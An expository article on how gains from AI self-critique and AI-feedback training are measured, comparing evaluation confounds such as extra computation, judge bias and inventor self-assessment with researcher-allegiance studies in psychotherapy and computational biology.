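# Allegiance bias and placebo controls in evaluating AI self-critique and AI feedback

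## How self-critique and AI-feedback methods work and how their gains are measured

Self-critique and AI feedback are two related ways of improving large language models. In critique-and-revise, a model answers a question, the same model or another one criticises the answer, and a model rewrites it using the criticism. In AI feedback, developers train a model on another model's judgements instead of human ones. Much of its appeal is that human judgements are slow and expensive to collect. The papers that introduced these methods mostly reported large gains.

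It is harder to measure how much of the gain comes from the criticism itself, because a model that receives a critique also gets a second attempt, a longer prompt and often a fuller statement of the task. Whoever compares the old and new answers may also know which is which, and the people running the comparison are often the ones who invented the method.

Psychotherapy researchers met the same difficulties much earlier. *Placebo Effects in Psychotherapy* (Enck and Zipfel, 2019) recounts that Jerome Frank was already calling for clearly defined control groups in therapy research in the 1950s. The field has since developed tools for separating a treatment's active ingredient from everything around it. These tools may carry over to AI, but the analogy needs testing.

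### One cycle of critique and revision

Suppose a user asks a model how long a train journey takes if the train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 13:05. The model's draft answer is 4 hours 25 minutes. In a second call, the model receives the question and the draft, with an instruction to find any errors. It writes that four hours after 9:40 is 13:40, which is later than the arrival time, so the journey must take less than four hours. In a third call, it receives the question, the draft and this critique, with an instruction to write a better answer. It now gives 3 hours 25 minutes, which is correct. A direct answer would have taken one call instead of three.

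Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) generalised this in *Self-Refine*. With no extra training, a single model $M$ drafts an answer $y_0$ to a question $x$, writes feedback $f_0 = M(x, y_0)$, and then writes a revision $y_1 = M(x, y_0, f_0)$, using different instructions for each step. The loop repeats for up to four rounds, and each revision prompt includes all the earlier drafts and critiques. Worked examples in the prompt steer the model towards critiques that identify a particular phrase and propose a specific change.

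The gains varied widely by task. With GPT-4, the preference score for dialogue responses rose from 25.4 to 74.6, while accuracy on school mathematics rose only from 92.9 to 93.1. In mathematics the critic mostly failed to notice errors, and in 94% of cases ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 successes and 35 failures by hand. Bad feedback explained nearly all the failures, but in a third of the successes the feedback was partly wrong and the revision was still right. They took this as a sign that the refining step is resilient, but one would equally expect it if some of the improvement came simply from making a second attempt.

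*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) adds a scorer and a memory. An actor model attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a third model writes a short reflection on what went wrong. The actor then tries again with the last one to three reflections in its prompt. An agent using this loop completed 130 of 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation. The evaluator can be a simple rule, a model or a set of program tests. For questions about Wikipedia articles, however, Shinn and colleagues checked each attempt against the answer key and told the agent whether it had succeeded.

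*Falsification, Not Exposure*, a 2026 study of code repair, distinguishes a critique that a model merely asserts from a counterexample that comes from running the program. It argues that an asserted critique may sound plausible but still reflect the same model's habits. An answer key or a failed test adds information from outside the model. The train example had no outside information, so the whole improvement had to come from the model that made the mistake.

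### From critiques and choices to training data

Feedback can also change the model instead of the answer. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) describes both uses in one scheme, in which a model produces an output, something scores or criticises it, and developers use that feedback to refine the output or update the model.

The older form of such training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and developers use these comparisons to train a "preference model" or "reward model" to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the language model, by trial and error, to give answers that score highly. Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, replaces part of the human contribution with a short list of written principles. The paper *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes two stages.

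The first stage is critique-and-revise on a large scale. They took a model that earlier training had made helpful but not harmless and gave it 182,831 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. One such prompt asks for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The model complies, criticises its own reply as an invasion of privacy, and rewrites it as advice against the idea. Each prompt went through four rounds, with one of 16 principles drawn at random for each round. Bai and colleagues then paired the original prompts with the revised answers, left the critiques out, and trained a fresh model on the pairs, along with ordinary helpful answers. That model learns to give the revised sort of answer straight away. (The critique may not be essential even here, since skipping it made no noticeable difference for their large models.)

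In the second stage, the newly trained model writes two answers to each prompt. A separate feedback model reads both answers and a principle, such as a request to pick the less harmful one, and chooses between them. The label is the pair of probabilities it gives to the two answers, say 0.8 and 0.2, which preserves some of its uncertainty. A preference model is then trained on these labels and 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, so the method replaces human labels only for harm. The rest of the procedure follows RLHF.

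The general name for this second stage is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In statistical terms, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 review, puts it, RLAIF swaps the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to $y_2$ for the probability that a model does:

$$P_{\text{human}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) \;\rightarrow\; P_{\text{AI}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$$

Everything then depends on how closely the second tracks the first, and on what training does with the difference.

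Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared human and AI preference labels. They gave a labelling model a text and two candidate responses, and used the probabilities it assigned to "1" and "2" as the preference label. Because the order of the candidates can affect the choice, they ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results. They also tried training without a reward model. In that version, the labeller grades each answer from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward is the probability-weighted average grade, $\sum_i i\,P(i \mid y, x)$, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1.

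### Accuracy, win rates and judge scores

When questions have known answers, researchers report accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right. Summaries and conversations have no answer key, so researchers usually report a win rate. A judge compares answers from two systems, and A's win rate against B is the share of cases in which the judge prefers A, so 50% means parity. Lee and colleagues found that human judges preferred summaries from the model trained on AI feedback to those from its starting model 71% of the time. The figure for the model trained on human feedback was 73%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The labeller in this main experiment was much larger than the model being trained. With a labeller of the same size, the win rate was 68%.

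A win rate depends on what the judges have been asked to prefer. Bai and colleagues paid workers to compare models in conversation and converted their choices into Elo scores, a rating system from chess in which only the differences between scores matter. They told the workers to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The workers whose earlier choices had trained the rival human-feedback model had no such instruction, and Bai and colleagues thought the older data probably rewarded evasiveness. The rival model was therefore judged by a different standard from the one it was trained on. Constitutional AI may well deserve its lead, but part of the lead could reflect the change of instructions.

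The judge is increasingly a model itself. An LLM judge can choose between two answers, score a single answer, or grade it against a reference solution. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But when two very similar answers swapped places, GPT-4 kept the same verdict in only 65% of cases. When Zheng and colleagues padded answers by repeating a list in different words, two of the three judges they tested preferred the padded version 91% of the time, while GPT-4 did so less than 9% of the time. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) also note in their survey *LLMs-as-Judges* that an answer that scores 5 can lose a direct comparison with one that scores 4.

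A bias towards length is a particular problem here because the methods under test can lengthen answers. Lee and colleagues found longer responses after training on either human or AI feedback, although both models kept an advantage after a correction for length. Evaluation can also become circular. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025 edition) points out that the same judging methods now supply both training labels and evaluations, so a model can learn one judge's preferences and then be evaluated by a similar judge.

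### What a before-and-after comparison leaves uncontrolled

The simplest test of critique-and-revise compares the draft with the revision. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that the result can depend on how the revising is stopped. Some earlier experiments had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, which in effect let the model keep guessing until it reached the right option. With that help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of common sense rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Without it, one round of self-correction lowered accuracy to 38.1%.

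A poorly written first prompt can also inflate the measured gain from self-critique. In one Self-Refine task, the model had to write text containing 20 to 30 given concepts, but only the feedback prompt made clear that the text had to include all of them. Coverage of the concepts rose from 44.0% to 67.0% in the original experiment. When Huang and colleagues added the missing instruction to the first prompt, coverage reached 81.8% without any critique, using one model call instead of the original method's seven.

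In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that much of the confusion about self-correction came from mixing three questions: whether a model can improve its own best answer unaided, whether it can do so with outside information, and whether the final result beats other ways of using the same effort. Comparing a draft with its revision can help answer the first two if the draft was a serious attempt, but it can't answer the third. Kamoi and colleagues surveyed work up to May 2024 and found no convincing case of a model correcting itself on general tasks through prompting alone. They found good evidence of correction where reliable external feedback was available or where developers had trained the model extensively for it.

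These results come from models that are now several generations old. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, a 2025 benchmark study, found that newer models, especially those built for reasoning, increasingly correct themselves, though each additional round helps less. This changes the conclusion about models' ability, but the before-and-after design still has the same faults, and the cause of a real gain is as hard to identify as the cause of a spurious one.

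### Accounting for a gain

If accuracy on a set of timetable questions rises from 70% to 80% after one cycle, and a judge also prefers the revised explanations, any of the following could have contributed to the improvement.

| Possible source | How it could arise in the train example |
|---|---|
| Specific effect: what the critique says | The remark about 13:40 shows the model where the draft went wrong. |
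| Prompt form | Any request to check an answer makes the model set out its arithmetic, whatever the critique contains. |
| Extra computation | The model makes three calls, and a fresh attempt might have reached 3 hours 25 minutes anyway. |
| Judge bias | The judge prefers the revised explanation because it is longer. |
| Researcher choices | The researchers polish the revision prompt and neglect the first one. |
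| Noise | A second run produces different drafts and a different score. |

The specific effect is the part of the gain that the method's theory is meant to explain. Prompt form and extra computation are common factors, meaning that many methods share them. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* classifies Self-Refine as a way of using more computation on an answer, which is accurate whether or not the critiques are any good. Judge bias hardly arises when answers are scored against an answer key, but it can be serious for dialogue. Noise is easy to underestimate. When Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4-Turbo on 200 mathematics problems, its accuracy fell from 91.5% to 90.0% after two rounds of self-correction. That is a loss of three problems, and the standard error of a single such score is about two percentage points.

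These parts do not necessarily add up, so measuring the common factors and subtracting them may not isolate the effect of critique. When Huang and colleagues reran the concept-coverage task, the critique cycle raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1% with the original first prompt, but lowered it from 81.8% to 75.1% with the better first prompt. Because the change depended on the first prompt, these figures do not yield a single "effect of critique".

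Medicine has the same problem. Drug trials usually assume that a patient on the drug gets the drug's effect plus the placebo effect, so that subtracting the placebo group's response leaves the drug's own effect. *Novel study designs to investigate the placebo response* calls this the additive model. If the combined effect is smaller than the sum of the two, subtraction makes the drug look weaker than it is. In *Randomised Controlled Trials May Underestimate Drug Effects*, Lund, Vase and colleagues (2014) tested the additive model on 48 healthy volunteers with experimentally induced jaw pain, varying what the volunteers received independently of what they were told.

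### Trial statistics and the comparison with psychotherapy

A few terms from clinical research recur in this subject. In a randomised trial, researchers assign treatments by chance, so the groups differ at the outset only by luck. The control group receives the comparator, which might be no treatment, usual care or a rival therapy. A standardised effect size, often Cohen's $d$, is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores. A difference of 3 points on a depression scale with a standard deviation of 6 gives $d = 0.5$. A meta-analysis pools the results of many trials, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones.

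An odds ratio compares the odds of a yes-or-no outcome in two groups. If 60 of 100 treated patients recover and 50 of 100 controls do, the odds are 60 to 40 and 50 to 50, and the odds ratio is 1.5, but the treated patients were only 1.2 times as likely to recover. In *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios*, Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues (2011) warn that the odds ratio can substantially exaggerate the ratio of risks once an outcome occurs in more than about a tenth of cases.

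Psychotherapy trials are a closer comparison for this kind of research than the more familiar drug trials. A drug manufacturer can make a placebo pill that looks and tastes the same but lacks the active ingredient. In therapy, the treatment is a conversation, and Locher, Gaab and Blease (2018) argue in *When a Placebo Is Not a Placebo* that patients and clinicians can hardly take part in it without knowing what sort of treatment it is. Berger, Laws and Parker (2016) would therefore label the results of psychotherapy trials "partially-controlled clinical data" in *Double-Blinding and Bias in Medication and Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy Trials*.

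It is also harder to separate the treatment from its context in psychotherapy than in a drug trial. Time with a sympathetic doctor is a nuisance variable in a drug trial, but Enck and Zipfel count the frequency and intensity of contact among the things that make therapy work. Like therapy, a critique is delivered in words, which the revising model has to read. Deleting the critique removes its content, but it also shortens the prompt and removes the suggestion that something is wrong with the draft.

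AI evaluations differ from therapy trials in several ways, and some of the differences help the AI researcher. A language model does not hope to recover, at least in the sense that a patient does. It can also be tested under every condition from the same starting point. Enck and Zipfel explain that therapy trials cannot give each patient both treatments in turn, partly because the effects of the first carry over into the second. A model with unchanged weights and an empty prompt retains nothing from the previous run, so researchers can give it the same question and the same draft a thousand times and change only the critique.

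## Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy trials

The people who run a therapy trial are also part of the treatment's context, and they are often not neutral. Many invented, trained in or teach one of the therapies being tested. Psychotherapy researchers use the term "researcher allegiance" for a belief or stake in the superiority of one of the treatments. Since the 1970s, they have noticed that trials tend to favour the therapy preferred by the people running them. They still disagree about how strong this tendency is and whether it amounts to bias.

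### Measuring a preference

Most studies infer researchers' beliefs from what they publish, because beliefs can't be observed directly. In the "reprint method", raters check the introduction and methods of a trial report for signs of a preference. Falkenström, Markowitz and colleagues (2013), in *Can Psychotherapists Function as Their Own Controls?*, scored each therapy in a trial from 0 to 3. A therapy got 0 if the report merely mentioned it, 1 if the report cited mixed earlier evidence, and 2 if it cited evidence that the therapy beats no treatment. A therapy could get 3 if the report cited evidence that it beats a rival, explained why it should work better, or described its procedures at length. It got 3 automatically if one of the report's authors had developed it. The raters then subtracted the lowest score in the trial from the others, so a trial with scores of 3 and 1 had a relative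 allegiance of 2. Self-Refine, Reflexion and Constitutional AI would each score 3 in the papers that introduced them, because their developers wrote those papers.

Raters mostly agree on these scores, but their agreement doesn't show that the scores measure belief. Researchers usually finish writing a report after they have seen the results, so the introduction may be more favorable to the therapy that did better. Citing evidence that a therapy is superior also counts as allegiance, so researchers get a high score for a therapy with a good record even if they are only well informed.

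Dragioti, Dimoliatis and Evangelou (2015), in *Disclosure of researcher allegiance in meta-analyses and randomised controlled trials of psychotherapy*, used a different scale, developed by the psychologist Bruce Wampold, which runs from 0 to 5. A trial with no sign of advocacy can still score 2 if it gives one therapy better-trained therapists. Allegiance is supposed to affect results partly through unequal training, so the scale mixes allegiance with one of its supposed effects. National Elf Service's *Researcher allegiance*, a commentary on the study, points out that Wampold has an allegiance too, since he champions the view that all therapies work through the same common factors and that researcher allegiance explains any differences between them.

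Researchers can also assess allegiance by asking a trial's investigators or their colleagues. Colleagues may know of preferences that never reach print, but they may be relying on reputation, and they may know how the trial turned out. Self-ratings come from the person who holds the belief, but Maddox and Berle (2024), in *Allegiance effects in cognitive processing therapy (CPT) for posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*, doubt that people can reliably report a bias they are unaware of or would rather not disclose. They prefer the reprint method because it combines several indicators. No measure was generally accepted when Cristea (2019), in *Researcher allegiance in research on psychosocial interventions*, set out a plan to develop one.

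### The 69% figure

In *The Researcher's Own Therapy Allegiances* (1999), Luborsky, Diguer and colleagues used all three kinds of rating on 29 studies that compared treatments. Each kind correlated significantly with the results, and together they explained 69% of the variance between studies in how far one treatment beat another.

The correlation doesn't show that allegiance caused 69% of the variance in outcomes. It would look the same if researchers had simply backed the better therapy. Luborsky's team was also reviewing finished studies, so the researchers and their colleagues could have known which therapy had won when they rated the researchers' allegiance. A researcher whose therapy has just won a trial may well believe in it more, in which case the result has affected the rating.

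The 69% figure is probably also too high for statistical reasons. In an ordinary regression on 29 results, three predictors unrelated to the outcome would explain about 11% of the variance on average by chance. That is a small part of 69%, but it means that a new set of studies would probably give a lower number. The colleagues' ratings and the self-ratings also correlated only moderately, which is odd if both captured the same belief. And the figure doesn't measure how much of a patient's improvement is due to the researcher. *Biases in research* (Leichsenring, Abbass and colleagues, 2016) nevertheless presents it as a finding about outcomes in psychotherapy research in general, which is a broad claim to base on 29 studies.

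### Later and smaller estimates

Munder, Brütsch and colleagues (2013), in *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research*, pooled 30 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.262 between allegiance and outcome. That correlation explains about 7% of the variance (0.262 squared), a tenth of the 1999 figure. It held across types of treatment, groups of patients and ways of measuring allegiance. It did vary with the reviewers' own allegiance to the hypothesis that allegiance is a bias, so research on allegiance may itself be biased by allegiance.

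Falkenström and colleagues collected 39 trials in which the same therapists delivered both treatments. Each extra point of relative allegiance was associated with an increase of 0.10 in the standardised difference between the treatments. The largest possible allegiance gap, three points, would therefore correspond to an increase of 0.30, which is at least as large as many real differences between therapies.

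These studies mostly compare one therapy with another. Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues (2015), in *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy*, looked instead at trials that compared a therapy with a control such as a waiting list or usual care. They took 30 meta-analyses, covering 240 trials, and split each into trials with an allegiant author and trials without one. For each meta-analysis they then calculated a relative odds ratio:

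$$\text{ROR} = \frac{\text{OR}_{\text{allegiant}}}{\text{OR}_{\text{non-allegiant}}}$$

A relative odds ratio above 1 means that the therapy looked better when an allegiant researcher was involved. The pooled value was 1.31 (95% interval 1.03 to 1.66). If half the control patients recover, and 67% of treated patients recover in trials without allegiance (an odds ratio of 2), a relative odds ratio of 1.31 would raise the 67% to about 72%. However, in 12 of the 30 meta-analyses the therapy did better in the trials without allegiance. Dragioti and colleagues had to exclude another nine meta-analyses because every trial in them had an allegiant author.

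| Subgroup in Dragioti and colleagues | Meta-analyses | Relative odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive behavioural therapy | 22 | 1.07 (0.85–1.34) |
| Supportive therapy or counselling | 3 | 1.44 (1.01–2.05) |
| Other therapies | 5 | 2.35 (1.10–4.99) |
| Author developed the therapy and also trained or supervised the therapists | 6 | 2.39 (1.15–4.99) |
| Author had a weaker link to the therapy and had not developed it | 8 | 0.64 (0.31–1.30) |
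| Researchers checked how faithfully therapists delivered the therapy | 9 | 0.99 (0.62–1.56) |
| Researchers did not check | 28 | 1.54 (1.01–2.35) |

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which tries to change unhelpful patterns of thought and behaviour, showed no significant allegiance effect. Dragioti and colleagues suggest that CBT researchers have become better at running trials. This fits a 1995 reanalysis by Gaffan and colleagues, described by Maddox and Berle, which found that allegiance predicted about half the variation in outcomes in cognitive therapy trials from before 1987 but had no strong effect in later ones. But the interval for CBT reaches 1.34, so it doesn't exclude an effect as large as the overall average.

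The largest figure in the table is for people who had both invented a therapy and trained or supervised the therapists. It rests on only six meta-analyses and has a very wide interval, but an early meta-analysis that Leichsenring and colleagues describe is consistent with it. That meta-analysis covered self-statement modification, a technique devised by the psychologist Meichenbaum, and found that his own studies showed larger effects for the technique and smaller ones for the placebo.

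Some studies have found little or no association between researcher allegiance and outcome. Maddox and Berle found none across 17 trials of cognitive processing therapy, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). But most of these trials showed hardly any allegiance, and with so little variation an association would be difficult to detect.

Schünemann, Jansen and colleagues (2025), in *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?*, concluded that there was no clear evidence of an allegiance effect in trials comparing humanistic therapies with others. Allegiance was a significant factor for only two of their five outcomes. Its estimated effect on symptoms was similar at the end of treatment (0.18, not significant) and at follow-up (0.21, significant). Both times, humanistic therapy did relatively better when the researchers had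 no clear allegiance against it. This looks more like a modest effect that the trials could barely detect than an inconsistent one.

### Bias or good judgement?

A correlation between allegiance and outcome has at least two possible explanations. The bias hypothesis is that researchers' preferences distort the results by influencing how they design, run and report trials. The true-efficacy hypothesis is that researchers come to favour the therapies that work, and a fair trial then confirms what they already had reason to believe. *Investigator allegiance and the evaluation of psychotherapy outcome research* (Berman and Reich, 2010) therefore distinguishes between allegiance as a possible confound and allegiance as a proven cause.

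An explanation between the two is that researchers who know a therapy well may deliver or teach it better. Their patients would then really benefit, but the benefit would come partly from the team and might not appear in an ordinary clinic. Whether this is bias depends on what the trial is supposed to measure.

The choice between these explanations affects what we can conclude about mindfulness-based therapies. An earlier meta-analysis had found that these therapies beat other active treatments but not treatments with strong evidence behind them. Goldberg and Tucker, in *Allegiance effects in mindfulness-based interventions for psychiatric disorders*, reanalysed 60 of these comparisons, with 5,627 participants. Mindfulness had an overall advantage of 0.13 standard deviations, but they found no evidence of an advantage in trials where allegiance was absent or balanced. Once they adjusted for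 allegiance, it no longer mattered whether the rival treatment had strong evidence behind it. If the bias hypothesis is right, the small advantage of mindfulness was never real, but if the true-efficacy hypothesis is right, adjusting for allegiance may have removed a real advantage.

In *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?*, Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2012) tried to separate the hypotheses by looking at therapies that should be equally effective. They analyzed 29 comparisons, from 20 studies, between versions of trauma-focused therapy for PTSD. If these versions are equally effective, researchers had no true difference to notice, and their allegiance should not predict outcomes. But allegiance explained 12% of the variance in outcomes.

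This is good evidence that true efficacy isn't the whole explanation, but the test depends on the different versions being equally effective. They may not be exactly equal, and researchers might have noticed a small difference. The results also varied little between studies, so 12% of that variation is small in absolute terms.

An earlier meta-analysis from the same group, *Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis* (2011), examined whether weak methods could explain the association in 79 comparisons of therapies for depression or PTSD. It tested study quality as a moderator, which changes the strength of the association, and as a mediator, which is a step between allegiance and outcome. Allegiance predicted outcomes more strongly in the worse trials, so quality was a moderator. True efficacy alone does not easily explain this, because a real difference between therapies should show up at least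 as clearly in a good trial. The evidence for mediation pointed to differences in the treatments' conceptual quality, roughly whether each was a full therapy with an established rationale. Allegiant researchers tended to compare their therapy with something less well developed, which partly accounted for their better results. But allegiances and comparators were not randomly assigned, so the mediation result is also a correlation.

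The ideal experiment would give the same trial to two teams with opposite preferences. Zimmerman and Marcus (2024), in *Does Researcher Allegiance Bias Outcomes in Psychotherapy Research?*, looked for cases where this had happened by chance. They found 19 pairs of trials in which both teams compared the same two therapies for the same disorder but favoured different ones. They counted a pair as evidence of bias if one team reported that its own therapy was better, while the other either reported the same of its own or found no difference. Ten of the 19 pairs fitted this pattern. They conclude that allegiance biases are not inevitable but are "ubiquitous".

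In the dissertation on which this work builds, *ALLEGIANCE ASSOCIATION OR BIAS?* (Zimmerman, 2021), seven of the 19 pairs were strong matches. Five of those seven fitted the pattern, compared with five of the 12 weaker matches, so the signs of bias were strongest in the closest comparisons. True differences between the therapies seemed the best explanation in a minority of pairs.

Ten out of 19 probably overestimates how often bias occurs, because a win paired with a draw can also happen by chance. Suppose that one therapy really is better, and that each trial has a 50% chance of detecting the difference. Even without bias, in a quarter of pairs the team that favours the better therapy would report a win and its rival would report a draw. Also, the main outcome was what the researchers concluded, including any spin they put on their data. That is arguably the right thing to measure for someone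 who reads only the conclusions, but it doesn't show that the patients' results differed.

Taken together, these tests make a fairly strong case that allegiance causes some of the association. None of them shows how much.

### From preference to result

Researchers can favour a therapy without falsifying anything. Leichsenring and colleagues note that allegiance often works implicitly, through ordinary design decisions. The most obvious is choosing a weak comparator.

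Leichsenring and colleagues illustrate several other decisions with a 2009 trial by Cottraux and colleagues, which compared cognitive therapy with supportive therapy for borderline personality disorder. The same therapists delivered both treatments. All had a diploma in CBT, and they received three two-day workshops in cognitive therapy but only ten hours of role-play in supportive therapy. The two therapies did not differ significantly on the main outcome at any point. The researchers also ran 39 significance tests on secondary measures, and six favoured cognitive therapy. At the usual 5% threshold, about two would be expected to reach significance by chance. In their published conclusion, the researchers nonetheless emphasised the measures on which cognitive therapy had done better. Leichsenring and colleagues chose this trial to illustrate the problem, so it can't show how common the problem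 is.

In the 39 trials that Falkenström and colleagues examined, the therapy with the higher allegiance score had a larger dose in six, more experienced therapists in five, and better-trained therapists in five. These are minimum figures, since about two-thirds of the trials did not report how much training or experience the therapists had in each treatment.

Having the same therapists deliver both treatments holds their general skill and warmth constant, but not their enthusiasm for each treatment. In another trial from Cottraux's group, the researchers acknowledged that they had asked CBT-oriented therapists to use methods those therapists considered ineffective. Of the 39 trials, 26 didn't mention therapists' preferences. Only one measured them, and another five tried to recruit therapists without a preference. The researchers in those six trials had shown no preference themselves, while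 average relative allegiance in the remaining trials was 2.1 out of 3. Because no trial took these precautions when its researchers had a preference, which is when they would have been most useful, Falkenström and colleagues could not test whether they work.

It is also unclear whether checks on how treatment is delivered would catch the problem. Dragioti and colleagues found no sign of an allegiance effect in trials with such checks. But nearly 70% of the trials in Falkenström's collection had formally checked whether therapists kept to the protocol, and only one reported a problem. A therapist can follow every instruction in a manual without conviction, and the manual itself can be unbalanced. The one trial that measured therapists' preferences compared two kinds of marital therapy, and its report got an allegiance score of zero for both. Yet the critic Jacobson argued that its manual for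 insight-oriented therapy included general supportive techniques that the behavioural manual left out. Neutral researchers can still run an unequal comparison, so the design needs examining even when the allegiance score is zero.

Selective reporting is the hardest route to study, because readers can't see the trials that disappointed researchers decided not to publish. According to Maddox and Berle, the team behind the project that Cristea described in 2019 will look for signs of allegiance in grant applications, then check whether allegiant applicants were more likely to leave negative results unpublished. Using grant applications would also avoid a weakness of the reprint method, since researchers write them before they know the results. The team had not published its findings when Maddox and Berle wrote.

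### Mixed teams

Allegiance distorts a comparison only if it is unbalanced. Leichsenring and colleagues therefore recommend either researchers who favour none of the treatments or "adversarial collaboration", in which academic rivals run the trial together. In such a collaboration, each treatment has a supporter who will object to poor training or a weak treatment manual. For the therapists, Falkenström and colleagues recommend separate teams in friendly competition, each expert in its own method and matched for experience. But a lead investigator can still recruit a less able team for the rival therapy.

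*Allegiance Bias and Therapist Effects* (Wilson, Wilfley and colleagues, 2011) reports on a trial in which investigators with different allegiances tested three treatments for binge eating disorder at several sites: interpersonal psychotherapy, guided self-help based on CBT, and behavioural weight loss. If allegiance had influenced the results, each treatment should have done better at the sites that favoured it, but the treatments' relative results didn't differ between sites. Wilson and colleagues conclude that a well-controlled trial need not suffer from allegiance bias. The trial can't show whether the collaboration prevented a bias or whether there would have been none anyway.

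Mixed teams can't stop anyone from choosing a favourable analysis after the data have been collected. To guard against this, Leichsenring and colleagues suggest registering the outcomes in advance, having journals review the design before the results exist, and giving the data to other research teams to analyse. They also suggest keeping analysts unaware of which group received which treatment, which extends the blind assessment that many trials already use.

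### How rarely researchers disclose allegiance

Disclosure would take less effort than any of these measures, but it is rare. Dragioti and colleagues examined 146 meta-analyses from high-impact journals and the Cochrane database of medical reviews, along with 1,198 of the trials they covered. They rated 793 of the trials, or 66%, as allegiant. Only 25 of those 793 reports mentioned allegiance, and only one assessed its effect on the results. Researchers disclosed their funding sources much more often, in 71% of the allegiant trials.

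The contrast is a little less damning than it looks. Dragioti and colleagues counted a trial as disclosing allegiance only if it used that word or a closely related term, but in about half of the allegiant trials, a careful reader could have found signs of the preference in the text. They also defined allegiance broadly. In 11% of the allegiant trials, the only sign was that the report explained one treatment more fully than the other. But in two-thirds of the allegiant trials, an author had developed the therapy under test, which is a substantial stake even under a strict definition.

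Meta-analyses did only slightly better. Twenty-five of the 146 reported allegiance, and six tried to assess or control for it. Reviewers can also have a stake. Dragioti and colleagues found signs of author allegiance in 56 meta-analyses, and in 50 of these an author had also worked on one of the allegiant trials under review. They propose that every report state each author's role in relation to the therapy being tested, as journals already require for financial interests.

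## Researchers who test their own AI methods

The paper that introduces an AI method usually also reports the first test of it, so the researchers' stake in the results is easy to see. It is harder to tell how much their involvement affected those results. Computational biologists have tried to measure this in their own field, where new methods are also programs that other people can rerun.

### New methods in computational biology

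Journals and referees normally require researchers who propose a new method of analysis to compare it with older ones. Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky (2011), in *The self-assessment trap*, complain that this forces researchers to be "judge, jury and executioner". They surveyed 57 papers in which researchers had assessed their own methods, and found none that presented a method as good but not the best. Most papers that reported the best performance used only one or two measures of it. When papers used more than two, most methods did not come first on all of them, so some researchers had probably picked the measures that suited their methods.

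*The self-assessment trap* (2011), a Simply Statistics blog post with the same title as the letter, describes a series of talks on programs that align short stretches of DNA. Every speaker's table ranked the speaker's own program first and a program called Bowtie second. The blogger's only conclusion was that Bowtie was the best. This is an anecdote, but the reasoning is sound because the speakers agreed about Bowtie and had no stake in it.

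A survey of which methods win can't show whether the new ones really were better. Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021), in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, addressed this by following the same comparison across papers. They studied methods for cleaning raw data from a chip that measures chemical marks on DNA. For example, the inventors of method B might compare it with an older method A, and a later paper might introduce method C and compare all three. The inventors of C want C to win, but they have no obvious reason to favour B over A.

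Buchka and colleagues found 19 such pairs in 27 papers. The newer method ranked above the older one in 18 of 19 comparisons (94.7%) in the papers that introduced it, but in only 64.3% of 77 neutral comparisons of the same pairs, with ties counting as half. Counting each experiment within a paper separately gave 83.2% for the inventors and 61.2% for neutral authors. A method that was no better than its rival would win about half the time, so the newer methods were probably better on average, but they won much less often than their inventors' papers suggested.

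The person who extracted these results knew which papers were neutral and expected to find a bias. The comparisons also overlap too much for ordinary confidence intervals to be valid. Some of the drop would occur even if every inventor were fair. If journals publish a method only when it beats its rivals, the published methods will include some that won by luck, and these will do worse in later tests.

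### Swapping the evaluations

In *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) tested two pairs of methods, each pair designed for the same task. They first reran each method's original evaluation, then tested it with the data, comparison methods and scoring used to evaluate the other method in its pair. All four methods did well in the evaluations their inventors had designed, but three did worse in the other evaluation.

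| Method | Task | Inventors' own evaluation | Rival's evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PINSPlus | Grouping cancer patients | Clearly the best at finding groups with different survival | Among the three worst by number of data sets with a significant survival difference |
| NEMO | Grouping cancer patients | Best or close to best on four measures | Still the best |
| SFMEB | Finding genes whose activity differs | Best in 13 of 15 settings | Worse than every competitor in 17 of 24 settings |
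| MBCdeg | Finding genes whose activity differs | Good in most settings, with some outright failures | Worse than every competitor in 10 of 15 settings |

The data sets made the most difference. This was surprising for PINSPlus, because its inventors had tested it on 34 types of cancer, including all ten that NEMO's inventors used, and had found significant differences in survival for nine of those ten. Nießl and colleagues attributed its poor performance on NEMO's versions of the data mainly to differences in how the two teams had prepared them. Few readers would expect data preparation to favour one method.

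This can happen without cheating, and Nießl and colleagues do not assume that any of the inventors tuned an evaluation to favour their method. In one case, a software default had caused errors that favoured the methods competing with SFMEB, and correcting them increased SFMEB's lead. Inventors also know their own method better than competing ones. Buchka and colleagues point out that inventors are likely to look for a bug when their own method gives a bad result, but to accept the same result from a competing method. An independent test can have the opposite bias, because an outsider may use the new method badly.

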